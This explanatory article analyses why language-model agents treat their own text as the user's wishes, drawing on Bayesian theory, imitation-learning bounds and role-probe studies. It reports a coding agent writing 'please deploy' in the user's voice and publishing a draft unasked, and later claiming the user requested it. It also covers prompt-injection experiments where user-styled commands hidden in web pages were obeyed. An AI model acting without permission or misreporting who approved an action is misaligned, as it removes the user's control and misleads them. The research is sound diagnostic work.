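# How language models come to treat their own text as the user's wishes, and how this compounds errors in agent sessions

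## How a conversation is stored and read back by the model

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and coding agents such as Claude Code run on language models, which are programs that continue a given text. At every turn, the model rereads the whole conversation, including its own earlier text. It can then treat its own sentences as the user's, or treat them as its own but still rely on them as a settled account of what the user wants. In both cases, an early mistake stays in the text that the model continues at every later step.

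A user asks a coding agent to list the worst typos in a draft article, and the agent lists five. Without waiting for an answer, it writes "leave them, please deploy" and runs the command that publishes the article, with all five typos still in it. The user had said nothing about publishing. This example is a shortened version of a real session that Dwyer (2026) reported in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*.

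### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens x₁ to xₙ, it computes a probability for every token that could come next:

P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 such steps, and from the second step on, the input includes the model's own output. The formula has no term for who wrote a token, so authorship can affect the prediction only if the input tokens, the x's, indicate it.

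Role tags put it there. The record, meaning the full text that the model receives at each turn, holds system instructions from whoever runs the service, the user's messages, the model's own messages and the results of tools such as a web search or a command line. A role tag is a marker in the record that shows whose text follows: system, user, assistant (the model) or tool. Programmers seldom write these tags by hand. They keep the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and a content, and a chat template, a formatting rule that comes with the model, turns the list into a single sequence. Had the agent stopped after its list, and had the user then asked for corrections, the record would look roughly like this, with the tags put into words:

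> (user's message begins) List the worst typos in my draft. (message ends) (assistant's message begins) There are five. The first is in the title … (message ends) (user's message begins) Please fix them. (message ends) (assistant's message begins)

Real tags usually consist of special tokens and differ from model to model. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, compares two chat models built from the same base model. One has tokens for the start and end of the user's messages, while the other has tokens that name each speaker. Either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong tokens, because a tag works only if the model's training data used it consistently.

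The template adds the last tag in the example, which has nothing after it, so that the model continues with a reply. Hugging Face warns that without this tag, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

A reply ends when the model produces an end-of-turn token. When the software around the model detects this token, it stops generating text and returns control to the user. OpenAI's harmony format, documented for its downloadable gpt-oss models, has one stop token for a finished answer and another for a request to run a tool. Before adding a finished answer to the conversation record, the software replaces its stop token with the ordinary end-of-message token, so the model's past replies end with the same token as the user's messages.

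The same format allows a model to write several messages in a row, such as its reasoning and then its answer. The model then generates the opening tag of the second message itself, including the role name. The role should be "assistant", but the model predicts it like any other token and could write "user" unless the software rules that out. The model may also write in the user's voice without generating a tag. After a list of typos, for example, a natural next line in a dialogue is the user's reaction, and a model that fails to stop may write it. The result is a self-written user turn, a message in the user's voice that the model generated.

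### The harness and its loop

The model only produces tokens. A second program, the harness, builds the record, runs the model's tool calls and passes on what the user types. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness adds the user's message to the record and sends the record to the model. The model answers with a message for the user or with a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the record and sends the whole record to the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message for the user, which ends the turn.

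A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. In the typo session, the deployment is one of them, and unless the harness asks for permission first, no person reviews the words "please deploy" before the command runs.

Each request from Codex stands alone, so it has to include the entire history. If every round adds k tokens, n rounds transmit k + 2k + … + nk = kn(n + 1)/2 tokens in total, which grows with the square of n. Providers reduce the computation through prompt caching, which reuses earlier work for the unchanged part of the record. This works only if the new record begins with exactly the same tokens as the old one, so Codex avoids changing earlier messages when it can. If the working directory changes during a session, for example, Codex appends a message about the change and leaves the outdated one in place. Appending preserves the cache, but it also leaves any wrong sentence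 in the record.

The conversation record cannot grow forever, because every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for input and output together. Once a Codex session passes a set threshold, the harness performs compaction, replacing the record with a summary or another shorter substitute. In an early version, the user started compaction by typing a command. The model then received the conversation with instructions to summarise it, and the summary became the input for later turns. Codex now compacts automatically, through an OpenAI service that returns a shorter list of items. One of these items is encrypted, so a user cannot check what it preserves.

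After a model summarizes a conversation, the user's request may survive only in the model's paraphrase. If "list the typos" has become "prepare the article for publication", the model can't check the paraphrase against the original in a later step unless the harness has kept it. Cutting parts of the conversation can cause problems too. In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) described how ChatGPT truncated conversations that had become too long, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts. The user might not know which parts the model could still see.

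### What the model has of its own past

The model keeps no separate memory of having written its earlier text. At the next turn, that text is part of the input, as tokens between tags, in the same form as the user's words and the output of tools. Prompt caching does not change this, since it only reuses the computation from an earlier reading of the same tokens. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says more generally that a model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and that it rarely knows the user's full situation or intent.

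Developers routinely write parts of the assistant's side of a conversation. Hugging Face explains how to prefill a reply, where the developer writes the first words under the assistant tag and the model continues as if it had written them. OpenAI also lets developers send whole assistant messages that no model produced. These messages have the same status in the record as ones a model wrote, and only their wording could reveal the difference.

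Many current models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and systems differ in what they do with it afterwards. For the gpt-oss models, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* recommends keeping the reasoning in the record while the model makes a series of tool calls and dropping it after the final answer. Codex, according to Bolin, sends reasoning back in encrypted form so the model can use it in later turns. Anthropic's developer interface keeps earlier reasoning by default for Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and later versions of each, and removes it for older models and for the small Haiku models.

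Whether the harness keeps the agent's reasoning affects how a guess comes to be treated as fact. Suppose the agent reasons that the odd spellings might be deliberate, decides to assume so, and then writes in its answer that they are deliberate. If the harness drops the reasoning, the model reads that answer on the next turn with no record that it was an assumption.

### The authority that each role should carry

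Role tags indicate how much authority a piece of text has, as well as where it came from. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how models are meant to read each tag. Text under the user tag comes from outside and needs a response. Text under the assistant tag is the model's own output, which it should trust and continue. Text under the tool tag is outside content, which the model should use but never obey. The word "deploy" is therefore an instruction if the user writes it, information if it appears on a web page, and an unapproved proposal if the agent wrote it.

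OpenAI calls its version of this ranking the chain of command. The October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* places system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages, and gives assistant and tool messages no authority. The first draft of the *Model Spec* (2024) left the model's own messages out of the ranking, while OpenAI's harmony documentation places them between the user's and the tools'. Wherever the model's text appears in these lists, it ranks below the user's.

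OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and made faithfulness to human intent its foundation, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The commentator thezvi judges in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the chain of command is fundamentally unchanged.

The user tag does not guarantee that a person wrote the text. OpenAI intends the user role for what people type, but also allows it to serve as "a catch-all for data" that the model is meant to receive. According to Bolin, Codex starts a session by inserting a message under the user tag that states the working directory and the command shell, and it may insert another with standing instructions gathered from several sources. These messages are mostly harmless, but they mean that models receive automatically inserted text under the user tag even in ordinary use.

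The chain of command ranks instructions, but much of what an agent writes about its user is description, such as "the user wants the typos left alone". That sentence is not an instruction, so a rule about conflicting instructions does not clearly cover it. The 2025 Model Spec bars the model from letting its own previous messages influence its interpretation of higher-level principles, but it is unclear whether a plain request for a list of typos counts as a principle.

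This is how the companies intend models to read a conversation. In practice, Ye and colleagues found that the style of a passage can outweigh its tags when a model sorts text.

### Three routes to the user's authority

Text that a model generated can acquire the user's authority in three ways, and the typo session has a place for each.

Misattribution means the model mistakes its own text for something the user said. For example, the agent wrote "please deploy" and then acted on those words as the user's permission. A correct tag in the record does not prevent this, because the error lies in how the model reads the record.

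In anchoring on own text, the model correctly recognizes earlier text as its own but still treats the interpretation of the user's wishes in it as settled. Suppose the agent has written "leave them" about the typos in an article, and the next day the user asks it to tidy up the article. The agent improves the layout but skips the typos, because it relies on its earlier decision to leave them without checking whether the user ever wanted that.

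Some reliance of this kind is unavoidable, since an agent that reopened every assumption at every step would get nothing done. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the new Model Spec in which a model helps someone compare job offers. The model may use priorities that the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes these assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. In the typo session, by contrast, the agent supplied the preference itself and never asked the user about it.

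Mislabelling by the harness occurs when the software stores generated or automatic text under the user's tag. In the example, if the harness stores "leave them, please deploy" under that tag, the model reads a record in which the user gave permission, and it obeys as it should. The repair belongs in the harness, which built the faulty record, rather than in the model's training.

Misattribution and mislabelling look the same to the user. In either case, the agent publishes the draft and, when challenged, may insist that the user asked for it. Telling them apart requires the raw record, including its tags, which users of commercial products seldom see. Dwyer (2026) blamed the harness in *Claude mixes up who said what*, a follow-up to the original report, then added an update saying that readers doubted this because they knew of similar behaviour in other interfaces and models.

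The routes can also combine. For example, an agent may misattribute "please deploy" to the user, and hours later compaction may condense the session into a summary that lists the deployment as approved by the user. If the summary replaces the original messages, the correct role tag is lost with them. Even a model that attends perfectly to roles will find an approval in the summary, and it cannot trace that approval back to a sentence the user never wrote.

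## Theory: why a model takes its own words as evidence of what the user wants

A language model can predict the next token well only if it works out what kind of text it is continuing. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, described this as inference about a latent concept, a hidden property that runs through a whole document, such as its subject or its task. Documents stay coherent over long stretches, so a model that has inferred the concept from the first half predicts the second half better. In a conversation, the hidden property that matters most is what the user wants. If θ stands for the user's wish, the prediction takes this form:

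P(next text | record) = Σ_θ P(next text | θ, record) × P(θ | record)

The sum runs over every wish the user might have, and the last factor is the model's estimate of how likely each one is. This estimate is implicit in the model's predictions rather than stored as a number, and every new message in the record can shift it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) starts from the same idea to explain both prompting and direct changes to a model's internal state.

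The assistant's messages also shift the model's estimate of what the user wants, and in text written by people they should. Suppose someone asks a colleague to "clean up this draft", and the colleague corrects the spelling but leaves the wording alone. A later reader can infer that the request was about spelling, because the colleague probably knew things the transcript leaves out, such as that a lawyer had already approved the wording. A model trained on many such exchanges learns to treat replies as good evidence of what was requested.

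When the model writes the reply itself, it has only the record to work from, so its choice between spelling and wording is a guess that adds no information about the user. But at the next step the guess is part of the record, and the model treats it as it would treat the colleague's reply.

The argument depends on the colleague knowing more about the request than the transcript shows. If the people in the training data had known only what was in their transcripts, their replies would add no evidence about the request, and training would not teach the model to use those replies as evidence of it.

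### An example with two intents

Suppose "clean up this draft" can mean two things. Under intent A, the user wants only the spelling corrected. Under intent B, the user wants better wording as well. From the request alone, the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. In its training data, replies match the intent 90% of the time. The model answers for A and corrects the spelling. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

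P(A | reply for A) = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ 0.93

The estimate has risen from 0.6 to 0.93, although the user has written nothing since the request.

The user now writes "It still reads a bit stiff", a message three times as likely under B as under A. The odds of A, meaning its probability divided by that of B, began at 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The message should divide them by 3, leaving 0.5, or a probability of 0.33 for A, and the model should switch to B. But the model's own reply had already multiplied the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, raising them to 13.5. The message lowers them only to 4.5, a probability of 0.82, and the model goes on correcting spelling.

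| Point in the session | Estimate of A if the reply counts as evidence | Correct estimate of A |
|---|---|---|
| After the request | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| After the model answers for A | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| After the user's message favouring B | 0.82 | 0.33 |

A second complaint of the same strength would only bring the estimate back to 0.6, and a third would lower it to 0.33, where the first should have put it.

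The model might also have answered for B. If it samples its reply from its own predictions, it answers for A with probability 0.58 and for B with probability 0.42. After an answer for B, its estimate of A falls to 0.14. Averaged over many sessions, the estimate is still 0.6. So an ideal Bayesian predictor that reads its own samples does not drift on average, but in each session it becomes far too sure of whatever it guessed.

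Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether real models keep this average constant in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They had Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 extend simple series of data with their own samples. The average prediction stayed constant over short stretches but drifted over longer ones, which would not happen with a Bayesian predictor. Bayes' rule therefore only approximates what these models do, and a real model may drift as well as become overconfident.

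### Observing an action and intervening

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) formally analyzes this error and calls it self-delusion. Its smallest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time. A model is trained on records of the expert's games, which show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. The model learns, correctly, that in these games the opened box always contains the prize. When the model plays for itself, it has to pick a box at random, yet it then predicts the prize with certainty, when the correct probability is one half.

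The remedy comes from the theory of causation, which distinguishes observing an action from intervening. Someone who observes the expert open box 1 learns where the prize is, because the prize's position caused the choice. An intervention sets the action by some process that has no access to the position, so the action contains no information about it. The notation do(a) marks an action set in this way. After an action a and an outcome o, the two kinds of inference are:

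observed: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

intervened: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The formulas differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that an informed expert would have taken this action. In the example with two intents, this factor multiplied the odds by 9. A model's sampled text should count as an intervention, because the model produced it without access to θ. The model can learn about θ from the effects of its actions, such as the user's answer, but not from having acted.

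A simulation in the same report shows how the error sustains itself. An agent chooses among five slot machines for twenty rounds. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert whom the agent imitates picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Ortega and colleagues printed three runs in which the agent treated its past choices as evidence and three in which it treated them as interventions. In one of the evidence runs, the agent played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times, although machine 1 was best. In another it played mostly machine 2, and in the third it found machine 1. In all three intervention runs, the agent ended on machine 1.

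A losing agent keeps choosing the same machine because each choice raises its confidence in that machine more than a loss lowers it. Choosing a machine multiplies the agent's odds that this machine is the best, compared with any one of the others, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A loss divides those odds by 3, so each losing round doubles them.

A message treated as an intervention stays in the record, and the action a still appears in the last factor of the second formula because the outcome depends on it. For example, a model can make sense of "It still reads a bit stiff" only if it knows which version the user has just read. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) formally defines context pollution, the researchers' name for errors in a model's earlier answers that carry over into later ones. Each assistant message encodes an interpretation of the task, and pollution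 means that, on average, the model is less likely to answer correctly with its own messages in the record than with the user's messages alone. The paper limits this definition to cases where the user's messages are enough to complete the task. Often they are not, since drafts and tool results may exist only on the assistant's side.

Ortega and colleagues also applied the argument to chatbots. A model should treat a token it generated and the same token received from outside as two different symbols, but a standard language model processes both with the same function. Role tags could mark the difference if training taught the model that the assistant tag means "chosen by the model without inside knowledge". But chat tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, tends to teach the opposite. The example replies under the assistant tag mostly come from people or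 models whose answers suited the request, so the model learns that text under this tag is reliable. Correctly tagging the model's own text would then not reduce its anchoring on that text, and might increase it.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) offers some support for this. Models tended to keep an earlier answer when they could see it and took it for their own. When the researchers attributed the answer to another model of similar size, the tendency disappeared. The models changed their minds in 33.2% of cases with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, which is not a significant difference. A rational reader would give more weight to the other model's answer, since they would learn more from it than from their own. The simple account, in which a model takes any reply as evidence, is therefore incomplete, because the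 supposed author matters as well. The researchers also found underconfidence under criticism, which works in the opposite direction and could make a model give up a correct reading too easily.

### Training on other people's text and running on one's own

Exposure bias is a second reason errors carry over. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) defines it as training a predictor only on reference histories when it has to continue from its own predictions in use. After a mistake, the record contains something rare in the training text, such as a wrong step that nobody corrects, and the model has had little practice at continuing from there. Exposure bias comes from imperfect learning, whereas self-delusion comes from missing information and would affect even a perfect predictor of human text.

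Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a bound on the damage. A learner imitates an expert over T steps, and in the situations that the expert gets into, it errs with probability ε. The learner's total extra cost can then reach T²ε, so it can grow with the square of the number of steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square by assuming that a learner never finds its way back after a first mistake. That mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it spoils the T − t + 1 steps from there to the end. Adding up these products gives:

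expected bad steps = Tε + (T − 1)ε(1 − ε) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(T−1) ≤ T²ε

With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, the sum is about 4.9. With 200 steps it is about 18.8, nearly four times as large. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the two figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

The total loss therefore depends on how well mistakes can be repaired. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) made this precise in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They measured ε in the situations that the learner itself gets into, and defined u as the most that one wrong step can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra loss is then at most uTε. If the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T. For a coding agent, a misspelt word in a draft has a small u, but publishing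 the draft has a large one, because no later step can make readers forget what they have read.

The quadratic bound is a worst case, and later theory gives tighter bounds under some conditions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed imitation with the logarithmic loss, the usual training objective of language models. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the learner uses the same parameters at every step, the shortfall grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. If the total reward also has a fixed ceiling, the shortfall does not grow with the number of steps. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not increase with length, and in a simplified language task it stayed largely flat. The shortfall can still grow quadratically when the expert's choices vary at random, as human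 writers' choices do. The analysis also assumes that the learner sees the situation the expert is responding to. This assumption fails when the user's wish is hidden, so the results are less reassuring about misread intent than about ordinary slips.

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar bound for conversational models trained on fixed logs. If the model deviates from the behaviour in the logs by εᵢ at turn i, counting from zero in a dialogue of H turns, the loss of reward is at most a constant times Σ (H − i)εᵢ. In a dialogue of ten turns, a deviation in the first turn adds ten times as much to the bound as the same deviation in the last, so misreading the user early can lose the most reward. In the paper's example, a maths tutor makes a small slip and the pupil points it out or gets confused. The tutor then has to continue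 a conversation unlike any of the flawless ones in its training data.

### What training on the model's own output changes

The standard remedy for exposure bias is to let the model act during training and correct it in the situations it reaches. In DAgger, which Ross and colleagues proposed, the learner acts, an expert labels each situation it reached with the right action, and the learner trains on all the labels collected so far. Ortega and colleagues arrived at a similar procedure for a different reason. An expert who knows θ has to say what the right action would have been after the model's own choice, so that the model learns how little its own choice reveals about θ. A fixed transcript can't supply this, because if the model answers differently from the person in the transcript, the later messages reply to something the model never wrote. Ortega and colleagues considered this an open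 problem in 2021.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tested retraining in a small game. A padlock has 15 switches. The correct positions of the first ten are the same in every game, and those of the last five are random. The model learned from experts who knew the whole code, so it learned that the lock opens once a player has set the last switches. When it played for itself, it had to guess the last five positions but still expected the lock to open. Douglas and colleagues then retrained it on its own games, with the failures marked as failures. This reduced the model's false confidence. The gap between the predicted and the true chance of success, measured as a KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions), fell from 1.386 to 0.177. The success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%,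 because the model still didn't know the full code.

Training a larger model on more human text would not have the same effect, because a better predictor learns the link between expert actions and outcomes more accurately. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that guesses an author's name, "Maxwell", and then treats its guess as evidence that Maxwell was the author. They did not test this in a full-scale language model, and their formal analysis covers only a hidden state that acts in a single step.

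Much of the argument above no longer applies to a model trained over many turns with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for results. Its training included its own messages, and it is no longer tied to human text, so it need not give its own reply the weight that a person's reply would deserve. If the reward depends on what the user wanted, the model loses reward each time it keeps acting on a wrong guess, and this pushes its estimate towards the correct 0.33 in the example with two intents.

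But that happens only if the reward depends on a hidden wish. A coding exercise with a complete specification and automatic tests contains no unspoken intent, so a model can do well at it without learning to doubt its reading of a person. Training with simulated users has a different weakness: Wang and colleagues found that language models prompted to play the user often accept wrong answers or give away the solution. A model trained with such a user learns that its guesses tend to be right. The simulated user's errors enter a bound of the same form as before, so they too can grow quadratically with the number of turns.

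Experiments with slot-machine games suggest that RL reduces the problem without removing it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models a history of random choices in which one was repeated up to 100 times. The repetition was not evidence of which machine was best, but the 2-billion-parameter model still chose the most frequent option 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the 27-billion-parameter model. RL on the small model cut the share from 70% to 35% for histories with up to ten repetitions, but it stayed high for long ones. The larger model had a different fault, sticking with the best option it had already tried instead of exploring others.

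RL can also encourage early commitment. The agents in *When Greedy Wins* (2025) earned more after training, but they gave up on the best machine for the rest of a game more often than the untrained model did. In a typical game, they chose that machine either almost always or very rarely.

Another approach, on-policy distillation, has a stronger teacher model grade the text that a student model writes. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) found exposure bias in such a student, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had first learned from its teacher's text. The student's predictions differed depending on whether it was continuing its own text or the teacher's. The teacher's predictions also shifted more and more as the student's text grew longer. *SAGE-OPD* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in agents that work over several turns. An early error changes what the agent sees later,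 and the teacher becomes unreliable on histories it would never have produced. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues therefore apply the teacher's corrections only at selected turns.

### Why a model writes a user turn

Self-delusion and exposure bias concern text the model writes as the assistant. In the typo session, the agent also wrote the user's next message, which it could do because of how models learn dialogue.

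During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict every token in a huge collection of text. The collection includes interviews, plays and forum threads, so the model learns to write all sides of a dialogue. Chat tuning then uses example conversations, usually with the user's words excluded from the loss, the quantity that training reduces. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, the purpose is for the model to learn to write responses rather than to predict users' queries. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) gives the rule as a formula:

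L = −Σⱼ log P(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁) × (1 if tⱼ belongs to a reply, 0 otherwise)

Chat tuning gives tokens in the user's messages weight 0 in the loss, so it does not directly penalise what the model would predict in the user's place, and the model can still write as the user. *Magpie* (2024) uses this ability to generate follow-up questions. Its template for Llama-3-8B-Instruct contains one question and one answer and ends just after an opening user tag, so the model writes the user's next question.

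In a chat, the end-of-turn token normally prevents this. Chat tuning teaches the model to produce that token. The rule in *How Far Can Camels Go?* scores everything between an assistant tag and the next user tag, including the end of the reply. Suppose an agent finishes a message with "Shall I commit?", offering to save its changes to the project's history. If the model misses the end-of-turn token here, the most likely next line is "Yes, please". The model offered because it estimated that the user wanted a commit, and it predicts the user's answer from the same estimate, so the invented answer will tend to agree with the offer.

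Even a very reliable model can fail to end its turn when it should. If it produced the end-of-turn token with probability 0.9999 each time one was due, about one in ten sessions with 1,000 turn endings would contain at least one miss.

A user turn that the model wrote itself is also stronger false evidence than an ordinary reply, if the model reads it as genuine. In the example with two intents, suppose the model follows its reply with "Yes, just the spelling" in the user's voice, and that real users are 20 times as likely to write this under A as under B. The odds for A rise from 13.5 to 270, which is a probability of 0.996. When the real user then complains about the stiff wording, that probability drops only to 0.989.

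Some researchers give the user's words a weight in the chat-tuning loss. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) trained 525 models with different weights on prompts and responses. A positive weight on user text would keep training the model to write it, but would not by itself make the model write user turns more often, since that depends on the end-of-turn token.

### A direction without a size

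In the example with two intents, the size of the error depends on the assumed 90% match between replies and intents. With a 60% match, the final estimate of A would be 0.43, and with a 99% match it would be 0.98. Any match better than chance puts the estimate above the correct 0.33, so the error always favours the model's own guess. The percentage for an actual chat model depends on its training text and later training, and can't be derived from the theory alone. Gemma 2's 96% and 14% show how far apart two models from one family can be.

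The size of the effect also depends on how clear the request was. Ortega and colleagues expected it to be negligible when the observations already reveal the hidden information. If the user had written "correct the spelling and nothing else", A might start at 0.99, and the model's reply would harmlessly push the estimate to 0.999.

An unclear request can also cause failures that have nothing to do with the model's own text. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failures of long conversations to misunderstanding what the user wants, rather than to failures in carrying it out. Users leave things out, and the model fills the gaps with what an average user would want. The paper argues that a bigger model only gets better at guessing for the average user. This accounts well for a wrong first guess, but not for the model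 keeping that guess after the user corrects it. Liu and colleagues suggest that this happens because models often read a short follow-up as confirming their assumption when the user meant to correct it. Self-delusion would produce the same mistake, because a model that is already 93% sure of A will read an ambiguous message as agreement with A.

Agents add a further unknown because they may write hundreds of messages between two messages from the user. If each agent message counted as independent evidence for A, the second would already raise the estimate to 0.99. The messages are not independent, since an agent that has settled on one reading keeps repeating it. A good predictor should discount the repetition, but the small Gemma 2 model became more certain of an option the more often it appeared.

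## Measurements inside models: can a model tell its own text from the user's?

When the agent in the typo session rereads "leave them, please deploy", the record may still correctly tag the line as the assistant's. But the tag helps only if the model's internal processing distinguishes the line from the user's words. A language model processes the record in layers, usually a few dozen, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. Anyone with the model's weights can save these hidden states and check whether they differ between the user's text and the model's own.

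Earlier researchers judged role separation by what models wrote. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to give some roles priority over others. Ye and colleagues summarise later studies by several groups in which moving an instruction from one role to another often left the output unchanged. This might happen because the model misidentifies the role, or because it identifies the role correctly but doesn't apply the ranking. The output is the same in both cases, so Ye and colleagues measured hidden states instead.

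### How a role probe works

The measurements use a role probe, a small classifier that estimates from a token's hidden state which role tag the token appears under. Training the probe on real conversations would not isolate the effect of the tag, because text under a user tag also tends to sound like a user. The probe could succeed just by detecting questions and requests.

Ye and colleagues therefore started from web text, which belongs to no role. For each model, they took about 250 passages and made five copies of each, tagged as system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool text. They ran the copies through the model and recorded the hidden states of the passage but not those of the tags. The copies contain the same words, so any consistent difference between their hidden states comes from the tag.

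From these hidden states, the probe learns a list of weights wᵣ and a constant bᵣ for each role r. For a token with hidden state h, it computes:

P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ · h + bₛ)

The product wᵣ · h multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight and adds up the results. The denominator sums over all the roles, so the probabilities add up to 1. A passage's user score is the average probability of the user role over the passage, and the assistant and tool scores are calculated the same way.

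The researchers kept a probe only if it also worked on real conversations, which were not in its training data. In a conversation about growing tomatoes, with correct tags, the probe for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave the model's answers an assistant score of 96% and the user's messages a user score of 74%. Without any tags, the scores were similar, at 92% and 75%. The probe had learned only the effect of tags, so the style of the text must produce much the same internal pattern as a tag does.

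When the whole conversation was then put under a single user tag, the model's answers kept an assistant score of 92% and had a user score of 1%.

### Style against tag

Because one conversation about tomatoes is weak evidence, Ye and colleagues repeated the test with 200 conversations and four open models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They kept the messages that people had written and had each model write its own replies. They then placed each conversation under a tool tag, so that the tag contradicted the writing style throughout. If the tag determined the scores, the user and assistant scores would fall almost to zero.

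| Text and score | Under the correct tag | Under a tool tag |
|---|---|---|
| Users' messages, user score | 84–100% | 76–88% |
| Models' replies, assistant score | 93–100% | 85–98% |

The wrong tag lowered the scores by about 12 percentage points at most. The tool score of the users' messages never passed 20%.

The probe learned to detect tags in web text, so tags must leave some trace in the hidden states. But that trace is weak compared with the trace of style, and proposals to mark roles more strongly try to change this. A linear probe also finds only information that a weighted sum can pick out, so a model could keep track of the true tag in a form that the probe misses.

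For the system role, position matters more than style. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) suggested that models infer a text's role partly from its position in the record. In gpt-oss-20b, the only model in which they checked this, Ye and colleagues found that untagged text at the start had a system score near 100%, while the model's standard system message scored about 5% when it appeared a hundred tokens in. Swapping an instruction between the system and user tags may therefore change little because the model barely detects the swap.

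### From perceived role to obedience

In experiments by Ye and colleagues, text that imitated a role gained that role's authority. They had gpt-oss-20b work as an agent that summarised web pages, each containing a command that the user had not given. The command stayed the same in all 1,000 trials, while the text around it varied. They grouped the trials by the command's user score, which they measured before the model began responding. The agent obeyed the command 2% of the time in the group with the lowest scores and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

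This is a correlation, and the text around the command might have persuaded the agent in some other way. In a regression that controlled for the role the surrounding text claimed, a higher user score still went with more obedience. A co-author, commenting online as charlescye, argues from the experiment's design that obedience can't have caused the score, because it comes after the measurement. A hidden common cause would have to vary with the real role tags, respond to false claims about a role and also affect obedience, and charlescye considers anything that does all this to be the perceived role or part of it.

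The argument is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it by intervening on the probe's direction. According to charlescye, that direction reflects the perceived role rather than causing it, and early attempts to steer the model along it gave results that did not hold up.

### The same text under different tags

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, removed differences in style by using the same text in each role. They used 150 short descriptions of things like a ledger page, with no "I" or "you" and no instructions. Each description appeared once as an assistant message, once as a user message and once as a system message, and the rest of the conversation stayed the same apart from template formatting.

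At each layer, they measured how far apart the hidden states of the three versions lay. With D for distance and A, U and S for the three roles, the key figure is:

R_A = D_US / ((D_AU + D_AS) / 2)

R_A is small when the user and system versions are close together and the assistant version is far from both. Li and colleagues calculated the same ratio for the other two roles. By their definition, a layer marks the model's own messages if R_A comes out lower than both other ratios for at least 60 of the 75 descriptions they had set aside as a test. They say a model has a self-index if any layer after the first third meets this criterion.

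Thirteen of 25 open models set the assistant's messages apart in this way. The other twelve did not, though they may still process the three tags differently.

The researchers also asked each model who had written the message: the model itself, the user or the system. Seven models met the low threshold for recognising their own messages, which was to answer "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for those messages than for the others. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered "you" for 97% of its own messages and none of the others, while LG's EXAONE-4.0.1-32B passed with 17% of its own and 5% of the others.

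All seven were among the thirteen with a self-index. If the two abilities had nothing to do with each other, the chance of this would be:

(number of ways to choose 7 from 13) / (number of ways to choose 7 from 25) = 1,716 / 480,700 ≈ 0.004

A self-index therefore seems necessary for recognition but not sufficient, because six models had one and still failed the question.

The exact counts depend on the setup. In the main test, the tested message opened the conversation, which is unusual for an assistant message. Google's Gemma-4-31B recognised almost none of its own messages there, but it did recognise them when they answered a user's request. In this setup too, no model without a self-index passed.

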